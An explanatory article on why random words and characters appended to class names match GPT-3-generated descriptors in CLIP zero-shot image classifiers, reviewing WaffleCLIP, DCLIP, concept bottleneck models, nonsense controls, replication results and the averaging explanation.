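# Why random words can match LLM-generated concepts in CLIP image classifiers

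## How CLIP classifies images with text, and where generated concepts enter

CLIP is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Many image classifiers that use CLIP add short visual descriptions written by a language model to the class names, so "waffle" becomes "waffle, which has a round shape". In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that such a classifier is about as accurate when random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m" replace descriptions such as "a round shape".

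The finding matters beyond accuracy because researchers had also offered the descriptions as explanations: a reader could look up which ones best matched the image to learn why the classifier chose one class over another. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in classifiers of a different design, where random English words did as well as generated phrases once there were enough of them. The meaning of either result depends on how the classifier arrives at its answer.

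### CLIP and cosine similarity

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021 and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. An embedding can be treated as a direction in a space with several hundred dimensions. OpenAI trained CLIP on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. For each batch of pairs, training scores every image against every text by multiplying their embeddings, then adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score higher than mismatched ones. A picture of a puppy therefore ends up near its caption, "Pepper the aussie pup", and far from the captions of other pictures.

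The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings of length one, it equals the dot product $u\cdot v$, so some papers write the dot product instead.

To classify an image $x$, one writes a prompt $f(c)$ for each class $c$, for example "A photo of a waffle.", and picks the class whose prompt lies closest to the image:

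$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(f(c))\big)$$

Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text encoders, and $C$ is the set of classes. The procedure is called "zero-shot" because it requires no labelled examples of the classes, only their names.

The code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* has a worked example with an image from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes. The program computes the cosine similarity between the image and each of 100 prompts of the form "a photo of a ...", multiplies the cosines by 100 and converts them into percentages. "Snake" gets 65%, "turtle" 12% and "sweet pepper" 4%. These percentages imply that the cosine for "snake" was only about 0.017 higher than for "turtle". With margins this small, the wording of the prompt could well affect the result.

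One remedy is a prompt ensemble, in which the classifier scores several prompts for each class and averages the scores. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, OpenAI's researchers wrote 80 templates by hand. The templates, reprinted in *What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Liu and Farhadi, 2023), include "a bad photo of a ...", "a tattoo of a ..." and "the origami ...". Pratt, Liu and Farhadi's own method replaces them with whole sentences from the language model GPT-3, such as "A milk can looks like a large metal can with a lid." Accuracy on ImageNet was 76.69% with the generated sentences and 75.54% with the hand-written templates.

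### Descriptors attached to the class name

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, also took text from GPT-3, but asked for separate features rather than sentences. Later papers call their method DCLIP. For each class they put the question "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" and had the model answer with a list. They then attached each item to the class name in a prompt of the form "hen, which has a beak". The added phrase is a descriptor. The score of class $c$ for image $x$ is the average over its descriptors:

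$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi(d,x)$$

$D(c)$ is the list of descriptors for the class, $|D(c)|$ is its length, and $\phi(d,x)$ is CLIP's similarity between the image and the prompt that contains both the class name and descriptor $d$. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score. The method involves no training and weights every descriptor of a class equally. Averaging allows a class to score highest even if one of its features is out of view, and dividing by the length of the list keeps classes with long lists from gaining an advantage.

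Every prompt keeps the class name because descriptors are often relative. Menon and Vondrick point out that a "long tail" on a mouse is still shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. GPT-3 also generated some unsuitable descriptors. Some of those for "jackfruit" concerned its taste and smell, and for "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, GPT-3 described a wasp (*vespa* is Italian for wasp).

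With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.46% with the bare class name to 62.97% with descriptors. Part of that gain came from the weak baseline. When Roth and colleagues began both kinds of prompt with "A photo of a", as is standard for CLIP, accuracy was 62.01% with the class name alone and 63.12% with descriptors.

Menon and Vondrick called DCLIP "explainable by construction" because it computes its decision from descriptor scores that people can read. Many older methods explain a decision after the fact, for instance with a heatmap over the image, which may not reflect what the classifier computed. In one of their examples, plain CLIP labels a photograph of an aeroplane "albatross", while DCLIP labels it "airliner". A bar chart beside the picture shows high scores for the airliner's descriptors and low scores for the bird features listed under "albatross". People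 can also edit the descriptors. GPT-3 had described the groom at a "wedding" as wearing a tuxedo, so Menon and Vondrick added other dress, such as a dashiki or a kimono, and accuracy on weddings from other cultures went up.

Arithmetically, though, DCLIP is close to a prompt ensemble. With embeddings of length one, the average of an image's dot products with several texts equals its dot product with the average text embedding, so DCLIP in effect compares the image with one blended description per class. Menon and Vondrick discuss this similarity, but claim that DCLIP differs because its separate scores can be inspected and edited one by one. However, each bar in the chart for the aeroplane is the score of a text that also contains the word "airliner", and the bar alone does not show how much of that score comes from the descriptor.

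### Concepts that stand alone, with a trained classifier

The other design goes back to the concept bottleneck, a classifier that first scores an image on a set of human-readable concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. In the original 2020 version, experts chose the concepts and people labelled the training images with them. This is expensive, and few datasets have labels as detailed as those of CUB, a benchmark of 200 bird species annotated with 312 attributes such as a blue wing or a spotted head. CLIP and language models made it possible to build concept bottlenecks without experts or annotators.

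In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) generated concepts with a method they named LaBo. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases, and a text search deletes the class name wherever it occurs. A selection rule then keeps 50 phrases per class by default. It favours phrases that CLIP associates with only a few classes, and sets of phrases that cover many different features. For the 200 bird species in CUB, the default gives 10,000 concepts.

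Each concept gets a concept score, the dot product of its text embedding with the image embedding. If $x$ is now the image embedding, with $d$ numbers, and $E_C$ is the table of $N_C$ concept embeddings, one per row, the scores and the prediction are

$$g(x)=x\,E_C^{\top},\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max\big(g(x)\,\sigma(W)^{\top}\big)$$

The matrix $W$ has one weight for every pair of class and concept, learned from labelled images. The softmax $\sigma$ makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one (over the concepts according to the paper's text, over the classes according to its printed formula). All classes share all concepts, so a phrase that GPT-3 generated for badgers can count towards "skunk". But before training, LaBo sets each class's weights higher for the phrases generated for it.

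Yan and colleagues use a simpler version of the same design. They compute one cosine score per phrase and train an ordinary linear classifier on the list of scores.

The label-free concept bottleneck of Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, extends the idea to image networks other than CLIP. GPT-3 again supplies the concepts, and filters discard phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and phrases too similar to a class name. If $f(x)$ stands for the features that the chosen network computes from image $x$, two layers follow:

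$$f_c(x)=W_c\,f(x),\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max\big(W_F\,f_c(x)+b_F\big)$$

The first layer, $W_c$, is trained to reproduce CLIP's scores. For each concept, training makes the pattern of the layer's outputs across all training images more similar to the pattern of CLIP's scores for the same images, with extra weight on the images that match most strongly. Each concept score is therefore a learned estimate of CLIP's score, and concepts that the layer cannot estimate well enough are dropped. The final layer, $W_F$, is trained on the class labels with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, which leaves 25 to 35 concepts in use per class. The ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts in all.

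Comparing concept-based classifiers with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings, shows how the concept layer affects accuracy. On its code page, OpenAI implements the probe as logistic regression on CLIP's image features. It is a demanding comparison because, when labelled images are available, such a classifier is much more accurate than zero-shot prompting. In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI put the improvement on ImageNet at almost 10%. Over 11 datasets, using all the training images, Yang and colleagues measured an average of 85.72% for LaBo and 87.38% for the linear probe. With one training image per class, LaBo was well ahead, at 63.35% to 51.69%. The closest comparison for the label-free model is an equally sparse final layer placed directly on the network's own features, which reached 74.35% on ImageNet, while the concept version reached 71.95%.

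These models were attractive because they gave users decisions in words with only these small losses. LaBo's three highest-weighted concepts for "badger" include "black-and-white striped fur" and "coat is very shaggy". The label-free model also shows how much each concept contributed to a single decision, calculated by multiplying the concept's score by its weight. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also contributed.

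Such an explanation is only as good as the match between a concept's name and what its score measures, a property called faithfulness. Yang and colleagues point out that if images of stripes score as high as images of circles on the concept "usually round", the name misdescribes what the score measures.

The design remains in use. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies much of the label-free method to medical images of pneumothorax (collapsed lung). It takes its concepts from GPT-4o and uses a version of CLIP for medical imaging. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites further successors from 2025 and 2026.

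### Nonsense controls

A nonsense control is a rerun of one of these methods with its descriptors or concepts replaced by random, shuffled or irrelevant text. Published versions differ in how much of the original text they keep.

| Replacement | Example | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | "waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m" | The class name and the sentence frame |
| Random dictionary words | "foot loud", after a class name or alone | Real words with no bearing on the class |
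| One random list for all classes | "a round shape" after both "waffle" and "oysters" | Real descriptors, identical for every class |
| Lists swapped between classes | The waffle's whole list after "oysters" | A coherent description of the wrong thing |
| Words shuffled within a class | "a round shape, a grid pattern" becomes "a grid shape, pattern a round" | The right vocabulary in the wrong order |
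| Text from an unrelated field | "A photo of a food: a horned lark" | Fluent English about the wrong subject |
| Random vectors | Noise around the embedding of "waffle" | No added text at all |

The prompts about oysters and larks are illustrations. In the experiments, the replacement covers whole datasets. Most of these controls come from Roth and colleagues, who worked with DCLIP. In their test most similar to the sixth row, which was about category words, they put "food", the right category for a dataset of dishes, in front of the names of birds. For the random vectors, they drew 30 points around each class's text embedding.

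In concept bottlenecks, Yan and colleagues used one to five random English words as each concept. They also tried lists of similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", which make sense but all measure nearly the same thing. Random vectors would replace the concept embeddings themselves. The scores would then be a random projection, which multiplies the image embedding by randomly drawn directions.

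The random-text control tests something different in each design. In DCLIP, the nonsense always appears with the class name, as in "waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". Without "waffle", nothing would connect the prompt to waffles, because DCLIP has no training that could restore the link. In a bottleneck, "foot loud" starts with no link to waffles, and training creates one by finding whatever weight on that phrase's score helps separate the labelled images. If DCLIP keeps its accuracy with random characters, that is therefore no evidence that a trained bottleneck could do without meaningful concepts, and the random-word result in bottlenecks leaves open whether DCLIP gets anything from its descriptors.

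## Replacing generated descriptors with random words and characters

In their first experiment, Roth and colleagues pooled all the descriptors GPT-3 had written for a dataset, drew a few at random, and attached the same few to every class name. Because every class shared them, the descriptors held no information about how one class differs from another. The number drawn matched the average length of DCLIP's lists, so the classifier still averaged over about as many prompts as before.

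The eight test datasets included everyday objects and scenes, birds, pets, dishes, textures and satellite images. With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, average accuracy was 57.34% for "A photo of a ..." with only the class name, and 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptor lists. Using one random list for all classes gave 58.16%, two-thirds of the improvement from GPT-3's lists, and a random list twice as long gave 58.29%.

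Shared descriptors are still English phrases that roughly fit the subject. For a dataset of flowers, a shared list might include "five petals in a star shape", which suits flowers in general. The next experiment removed this connection to the subject by replacing the descriptors with random words and characters.

### WaffleCLIP

Roth and colleagues named their second method WaffleCLIP, after "waffling around" the class name. It replaces every descriptor with either a few random dictionary words or a string of random characters. Each string has as many words as the dataset's average class name, and as many characters per word. For class names that average two words of four characters, a string might be "aks@, pg2f".

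Every class gets the same 30 strings, 15 made of random words and 15 of random characters. The method needs no language model, no training and no images. Because the strings are random, Roth and colleagues ran it seven times, with new strings each time, and reported the mean.

The table gives the average accuracy (%) of three versions of CLIP over the eight datasets. ViT-L/14 is larger than ViT-B/32, and ResNet50 has an older type of image encoder.

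| Text added to the class name | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| GPT-3 descriptors (DCLIP) | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
| One random GPT-3 list for all classes | 58.16 | 68.80 | 54.71 |
| Random words and characters (WaffleCLIP) | 58.57 | 68.95 | 54.20 |
| Random words only | 58.18 | 68.73 | 55.24 |
| Random characters only | 58.59 | 68.02 | 53.79 |
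| Half random strings, half GPT-3 descriptors | 58.93 | 69.53 | 55.11 |

WaffleCLIP tied with DCLIP on ViT-B/32, and was 0.19 points behind on ViT-L/14 and 0.57 points behind on ResNet50. A single pair of strings, one of random words and one of random characters, was enough to beat the plain class name, and four pairs came close to the result with all 30 prompts.

Roth and colleagues mixed words and characters because neither did consistently well alone. On ResNet50, random words scored 1.45 points higher than random characters and 0.47 points higher than GPT-3's descriptors, so the type of random text can matter more than whether the descriptors are random or come from GPT-3.

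The two methods have equal average accuracy but differ in which images they classify correctly. Roth and colleagues counted the predictions that changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, when they added text to the class name. GPT-3's descriptors changed many more predictions in both directions than random strings did, even on Food101's dishes, where the random strings were more accurate. So the generated text affects the classifier, but new mistakes offset most of its corrections.

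The last row of the table suggests that the generated text also adds a little accuracy. With the total number of prompts unchanged, a half-and-half mixture of generated and random descriptors beat DCLIP by 0.34 to 0.39 points and WaffleCLIP by 0.36 to 0.91. The averages in that row for ViT-B/32 and ResNet50 come from the results for each dataset that Roth (2023) published with the code. The paper gives a higher figure for the combination on ViT-B/32, 60.21%, but those prompts also contained broad category words such as "food".

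### Swapped, shuffled and separate random lists

In separate tests, Roth and colleagues also swapped whole GPT-3 lists between classes and shuffled the words within each class's list. They then drew a separate random list for each class from the dataset's pool, first at the usual length and then at five times that length.

| Lists attached to the class names | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
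| No list | 57.34 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| Each class's own list (DCLIP) | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
| Lists swapped between classes | 55.03 | 65.69 | 51.72 |
| Words shuffled within a class | 57.55 | 67.91 | 54.31 |
| Separate random list for each class | 56.82 | 67.57 | 53.32 |
| Separate random lists, five times as long | 58.02 | 68.93 | 54.90 |

Swapping descriptors between classes was the only change that made all three models less accurate than with the class name alone. CLIP evidently does not ignore the descriptors, because a coherent description of the wrong class does more harm than random characters. Roth and colleagues explain that a class's descriptors often include words closely tied to it, so swapping them systematically pulls one class towards another.

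The separate random lists and the shared list from the first experiment have the same length, and both consist of GPT-3 descriptors drawn at random from the same pool. On ViT-B/32, the shared list scored 58.16%, above the plain class name, while the separate lists scored 56.82%, below it. This is probably because a shared list changes all the class prompts in a similar way and leaves their ranking mostly intact. With separate lists, some classes happen to get descriptors that suit the images better, which distorts the ranking. Longer lists even out these chance differences, which fits the recovery to 58.02%.

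On the other two models, separate lists scored slightly above the plain class name. The shared list beat separate lists by much steadier margins of 1.34, 1.23 and 1.39 points. Random text evidently works best when every class gets the same text, as in WaffleCLIP.

Shuffling the words within a class lowered accuracy by 1.01 points on ViT-B/32 and 1.23 on ViT-L/14, but only 0.46 on ResNet50. On the two ViT models, the shuffled words did worse than WaffleCLIP's random strings. Shuffled lists still differ from class to class, so they can distort the ranking much as separate random lists do.

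### Results by dataset

The averages combine datasets that behave very differently. The next table gives the results for ViT-B/32, with the standard deviation over repeated runs after each ± sign. The eight-dataset averages exclude the last three datasets, which Roth and colleagues added to test WaffleCLIP further.

| Dataset | Class name only | DCLIP | Shared random list | Swapped lists | WaffleCLIP |
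|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.01 | 63.12 | 62.89 ± 0.19 | 59.62 ± 0.13 | 63.31 ± 0.09 |
| ImageNetV2 (new test images) | 54.71 | 55.82 | 55.47 ± 0.24 | 52.51 ± 0.42 | 55.92 ± 0.08 |
| CUB (birds) | 51.28 | 52.47 | 52.64 ± 0.28 | 52.52 ± 0.41 | 52.38 ± 0.12 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.78 | 43.29 | 39.74 ± 2.69 | 33.63 ± 4.16 | 44.31 ± 1.07 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 39.12 | 40.47 | 40.29 ± 0.47 | 35.52 ± 0.32 | 40.56 ± 0.07 |
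| Food101 (dishes) | 82.59 | 82.79 | 83.82 ± 0.48 | 81.71 ± 0.35 | 83.25 ± 0.21 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.06 | 86.54 | 87.04 ± 0.27 | 86.28 ± 0.50 | 85.70 ± 0.25 |
| DTD (textures) | 43.18 | 43.99 | 43.35 ± 0.41 | 38.42 ± 1.14 | 43.16 ± 0.25 |
| Flowers102 | 62.89 | 64.01 | | | 66.27 ± 0.26 |
| FGVCAircraft | 24.99 | 26.94 | | | 25.66 ± 0.19 |
| Stanford Cars | 58.54 | 57.08 | | | 58.91 ± 0.17 |

EuroSAT has far more influence on the averages than any other dataset. Its classes are land-use types with generic names such as "Industrial" and "Residential", and accuracy on it varies by several points depending on the random draw. In seven runs with swapped lists on ResNet50, accuracy ranged from 21.8% to 35.9%.

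The later study *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. It measured how much higher CLIP scores an image against its correct label than against a wrong one. The difference was 10.18 for pets but only 0.99 for EuroSAT, on a scale where a typical score is about 24. When the difference is as small as EuroSAT's, minor changes in wording can alter many predictions.

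Some of the conclusions change without EuroSAT. Over the other seven datasets, ViT-B/32 averages 59.71% with the class name alone, 60.74% with DCLIP, 60.79% with the shared random list and 60.61% with WaffleCLIP. The shared list therefore matches GPT-3's lists here, whereas over all eight datasets it achieves only about two-thirds of their gain. Separate random lists average 59.68%, almost the same as the class name alone, so they appear to hurt accuracy in the eight-dataset average only because of EuroSAT.

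The results for birds may be the most surprising, because bird species often differ in details that a descriptor can name. Giving each species another species' list of descriptors changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on all three models. On ImageNet, where a swap can give a tool an animal's features, the same change lowered accuracy by 3.5 points with ViT-B/32. Swapped descriptors seem to reduce CLIP's accuracy only when they describe a very different kind of thing.

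GPT-3's text had a clear advantage on DTD, a texture dataset. WaffleCLIP did not improve ViT-B/32's accuracy there over the class name alone. For ViT-L/14, Roth and colleagues measured an accuracy of 52.87% with the class name, 53.94% with WaffleCLIP and 56.60% with DCLIP. On pets, random strings lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy from 93.30% to 91.98%, while DCLIP raised it to 93.89%.

On both the texture and pet datasets, the shared random list also beat WaffleCLIP on all three models. Since a shared list does not distinguish between classes, it probably helps by indicating the general subject, such as animals or surfaces. Part of the benefit of real descriptors on these datasets may therefore also come from indicating the subject.

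On Stanford Cars, GPT-3's descriptors lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy from 58.54% to 57.08%. Roth and colleagues suspect that the descriptors were less specific than the class names. GPT-3 described "BMW Active Hybrid" and "BMW 1 Series" with similar generic BMW features, which would bring the two classes' embeddings closer together.

Some of GPT-3's descriptors for aircraft described other things. It described the "Tornado", a fighter jet, as a "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud", and gave the "A300" airliner "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", which are parts of a camera. DCLIP still raised accuracy on aircraft by almost two points, so a gain in accuracy does not show that the descriptors were right. Over all 11 datasets, ViT-B/32 averaged 55.01% accuracy with the class name, 56.05% with DCLIP and 56.31% with WaffleCLIP.

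### Images unlike ordinary photographs

Three ImageNet variants contain unusual images for testing classifiers. ImageNet-R has artistic renditions, ImageNet-S has sketches, and ImageNet-A has natural photographs chosen to be difficult. Unlike random characters, which don't describe appearance, a description of how a class usually looks could mislead the classifier on these images.

| Dataset | Class name only | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP |
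|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 65.97 | 65.12 | 67.31 |
| ImageNet-S | 40.73 | 41.09 | 42.00 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.63 | 29.19 | 31.52 |

Random strings beat both GPT-3's descriptors and the plain class name on all three sets, and the descriptors did slightly worse than the class name on two. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a true description can fail: GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, but every strawberry in the sketch dataset is a colourless drawing. In that paper's tests with ResNet50, descriptors again lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, from 58.10% to 57.32%. On sketches, however, they raised accuracy by 2.2 points over a bare class name, so such mismatches do not always lower accuracy overall.

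### How close "comparable" is

Roth and colleagues describe the performance of WaffleCLIP and DCLIP as comparable. However, GPT-3's descriptors improved average accuracy on ViT-B/32 by only 1.22 points. A half-point difference between two methods looks small next to an accuracy of 58%, but it is about 40% of that gain.

Using random strings, WaffleCLIP reproduced all of DCLIP's gain on ViT-B/32, 89% on ViT-L/14 and 75% on ResNet50. The shared list of GPT-3 descriptors reproduced 67%, 81% and 97% on the same models, respectively. Most of the gain therefore remains without any class-specific meaning.

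Chance variation between sets of random strings does not explain these results. Roth and colleagues report WaffleCLIP's average as 58.57% ± 0.41, but the 0.41 is the root mean square of the eight datasets' standard deviations and is dominated by EuroSAT. If the datasets vary independently, the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.15 points across sets of strings, much smaller than WaffleCLIP's gain of 1.23 points.

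By the same reasoning, its deficit of 0.57 points on ResNet50 is too large to be the result of an unlucky draw of random strings. But using only random words erased the deficit, so it is better explained by how the random text was constructed than by a need for meaningful text.

Gare and colleagues later used the bare class name as their baseline, the same weak baseline that inflated Menon and Vondrick's gain. On ImageNet with ResNet50, they measured a gain of 4.16 points from GPT-3's descriptors. Roth and colleagues, with the stronger baseline, measured a gain of 1.50 points, from 58.16% to 59.66%, and WaffleCLIP reached 60.12%.

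### Later replications

Roth and colleagues presented WaffleCLIP at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023. They tested OpenAI's original CLIP models with descriptors from GPT-3, so a better language model or image-text model might change the outcome. Later work has mostly tested better language models.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) ran the closest replication in *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors*. OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-3 that generated the earlier descriptors, so they generated new ones with GPT-4o and reran all the methods on ViT-B/32. Over 13 datasets, accuracy averaged 57.55% with the class name, 59.05% with DCLIP and 58.82% with WaffleCLIP.

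Random strings thus reproduced 85% of the gain, but DCLIP, which uses the real descriptors, beat WaffleCLIP on 10 of the 13 datasets, compared with 4 of 11 in the original study. Accuracy on Stanford Cars no longer fell, rising slightly from 58.62% to 59.08%. Without EuroSAT, where WaffleCLIP was 2.29 points better, random strings reproduced 72% of the gain.

For each class, Lee and colleagues also found the most similar other classes and asked GPT-4o for features that distinguish it from them, which raised the average to 59.97%. This is 1.15 points above WaffleCLIP and the best evidence among these results that well-chosen descriptors can outperform random ones.

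But Lee and colleagues' method also produces many more prompts per class. When they cut both kinds of list to five randomly chosen descriptors per class, the comparative descriptors scored 58.66% and the ordinary ones 58.31%. They did not test as many random strings, though the original WaffleCLIP experiments showed little benefit from using more than 30.

Switching to a newer language model alone makes little difference to accuracy. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) compares descriptors from several models on ImageNet and reports 67.93% for GPT-3.5, 68.39% for GPT-4o-mini and 68.42% for GPT-4o. Changing the language model's prompt raised the best result only to 68.56%. The comparison does not include nonsense descriptors as a control. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, 2025) instead selects descriptions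 that separate a class from those CLIP confuses it with. It reports better accuracy on seven datasets, using a method designed to exclude the benefit of averaging.

Xue and colleagues compared CLIP's scores for prompts with a fitting descriptor, such as "a bird with a red beak", and prompts with an absurd one, such as "a bird with blue wheels". Replacing the fitting descriptor with an absurd one lowered the score by 0.23 on average over six datasets, while using a wrong class label lowered it by 5.91.

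The descriptor had the largest effect for Caltech's everyday objects, at 0.79, and for textures, at 0.52. For flowers, mismatched descriptors scored slightly higher than fitting ones. The texture result agrees with the earlier experiments, in which the texture dataset DTD was one of those where swapping lists hurt performance most and random strings fell furthest behind GPT-3's descriptors.

In *Do Words Matter?*, Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues (October 2026) extended the idea to finding abnormal regions in medical images. The systems they studied compare each part of an image with two text embeddings, one for "normal" and one for "abnormal". Unlike WaffleCLIP, these systems include a trained layer that can adapt to whatever vectors it is given. The researchers replaced the two embeddings with random vectors the same distance apart and retrained the systems. On seven datasets, the results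 differed from those with correct medical prompts by an average of only 0.16 to 0.26 points of AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates normal from abnormal cases.

Image-text models have improved a great deal since the WaffleCLIP experiments, in which ViT-B/32 reached 62.01% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports 85.01% for SigLIP 2, a 2025 image-text model. Lee, Xue, Gare and their colleagues all used OpenAI's CLIP, so their results do not show whether random strings still match generated descriptors in these stronger models. The original experiments give little basis for predicting this, because the gain from descriptors was larger on ViT-L/14 than on ViT-B/32 but largest on ResNet50, the least accurate of the three.

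## Why averaging over nonsense prompts can raise accuracy

Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain from random strings to averaging. A single prompt such as "A photo of a waffle." gives an imperfect estimate of where waffles lie in CLIP's embedding space, and averaging many variants gives a better one. The added text does not have to describe anything, as long as it varies the prompt and keeps the class name. Ma compares this to test-time augmentation, in which a model processes several slightly altered copies of an input and averages the results. Here the altered input is the prompt, not the image.

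### Averaging scores and averaging embeddings

Suppose class $c$ has $K$ prompts with text embeddings $t_{c,1},\dots,t_{c,K}$, and that these and the image embedding $x$ all have length one. The average cosine similarity is then

$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}x\cdot t_{c,k}=x\cdot\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}t_{c,k}\right)=x\cdot\bar t_c$$

As with DCLIP's descriptors, nonsense prompts can therefore affect the result only by moving the class's mean vector, $\bar t_c$.

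The mean vector is shorter than the individual prompt embeddings unless they are all identical. Its squared length equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the class's prompts, counting each prompt with itself. As formulated in *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's ensemble of 80 templates rescales the mean to length one. Without this step, a class whose prompt embeddings are widely scattered gets slightly lower scores.

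Averaging the prompts' embeddings instead of their separate scores can change accuracy slightly. In *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025), averaging embeddings was at most 0.3 points less accurate on two datasets and 1 to 3 points more accurate on two others.

### How shared text cancels

Splitting each prompt's score into three parts helps show how meaningless text could move the mean vector in a useful direction. The split illustrates the explanation, but Roth and colleagues did not measure these parts.

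$$x\cdot t_{c,k}=a_c+b_k+e_{c,k}$$

All three parts depend on the image. The class part $a_c$ is the average score of class $c$ over all possible endings. The shift $b_k$ is how much ending $k$ raises or lowers the average score across classes. The interaction $e_{c,k}$ is the remaining effect of ending $k$ that is specific to class $c$.

If classes $c$ and $c'$ have the same $K$ endings, the difference between their scores is

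$$s(c,x)-s(c',x)=(a_c-a_{c'})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_{c,k}-e_{c',k})$$

The shifts cancel, however large they are, but the interactions remain. If the interactions vary independently from one ending to the next, averaging over $K$ prompts divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{K}$. This leaves 35% of the original standard deviation with eight prompts and 18% with 30.

The plain prompt, "A photo of a waffle.", is only one of many possible wordings, so it has its own interaction, and when it is used alone, no other prompts offset that interaction. Averaging corrects a mistake when the class parts are in the right order but the plain prompt's interaction has reversed them. When the class parts rank the wrong class higher, adding more prompts only makes the mistake more consistent.

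If each class has its own endings, the average shifts $\bar b_c$ and $\bar b_{c'}$ differ, and the term $\bar b_c-\bar b_{c'}$ enters the comparison. This term is noise when the endings are random text, but useful when they are true descriptors. For example, "a grid pattern" should raise scores on photographs of waffles, and if only the waffle class's list contains it, only that class's score rises. Separate text therefore lets descriptors help tell classes apart, but it also introduces errors that shared text avoids.

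### An example with two classes

For example, CLIP might have to classify a photograph of a waffle as either "waffle" or "pancake". The scores below are invented cosine similarities, multiplied by 100. The class parts are 26.0 for "waffle" and 25.6 for "pancake", so CLIP should choose "waffle" by a margin of 0.4.

| Text after the class name | Waffle | Pancake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 25.9 | −0.2 |
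| "jmhj, !J#m" | 24.2 | 23.4 | +0.8 |
| "foot loud" | 26.1 | 26.5 | −0.4 |
| "aks@, pg2f" | 25.0 | 24.8 | +0.2 |
| Average, same three endings for both | 25.1 | 24.9 | +0.2 |
| Average, three other endings for pancake | 25.1 | 25.7 | −0.6 |

The plain prompt misclassifies the photograph because its interaction lowers the waffle score by 0.3 and raises the pancake score by 0.3. The three endings shift both classes' scores equally, by −2.0, +0.5 and −0.9. These shifts are much larger than the gap between the classes, but they don't affect the differences in the right-hand column. The ending "foot loud" gives the wrong answer by itself, but the average of the three is still right.

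In the last row, pancake has three new endings with an average shift of +0.1, while waffle keeps its own, with an average shift of −0.8. The difference of 0.9 in pancake's favour outweighs waffle's advantage of 0.4. The remaining 0.1 comes from the interactions.

This explains the order of the scrambling results on ViT-B/32. Of the scrambled lists, only the shared one cancels the shifts. Making separate random lists five times as long cuts the variance of their average shifts by four-fifths, which fits the recovery in their accuracy. In a swapped list, the shifts tend to point towards one other class, so averaging within the list does not remove them. Shuffling words within a class keeps some of the right vocabulary, so part of the shift still favours the right class.

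### Evidence from CLIP's text encoder

The explanation works only if CLIP's embedding of a phrase is roughly a sum of vectors for its parts. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that this is often the case. They embedded phrases that combine an attribute with an object, such as "a photo of a red car", and estimated a vector for each object by averaging its embeddings over all the attributes. WaffleCLIP does the same with random strings in place of attributes.

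Averaging the embeddings over attributes preserved their information about the object. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different states, prompts for every attribute-object pair identified the object correctly in 47.8% of images, and the averaged vectors did so in 50.8%. On UT-Zappos, a dataset of shoes, accuracy barely changed, from 55.7% to 55.3%.

Trager and colleagues also averaged over text to remove a known error. CLIP tends to confuse land birds and water birds when the background is misleading, so they wrote prompts pairing each kind of bird with each kind of background, then averaged over the backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. In a similar test with hair colour and gender, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.6% to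 85.5%. Unlike nonsense words, the added text in these tests described the source of the error.

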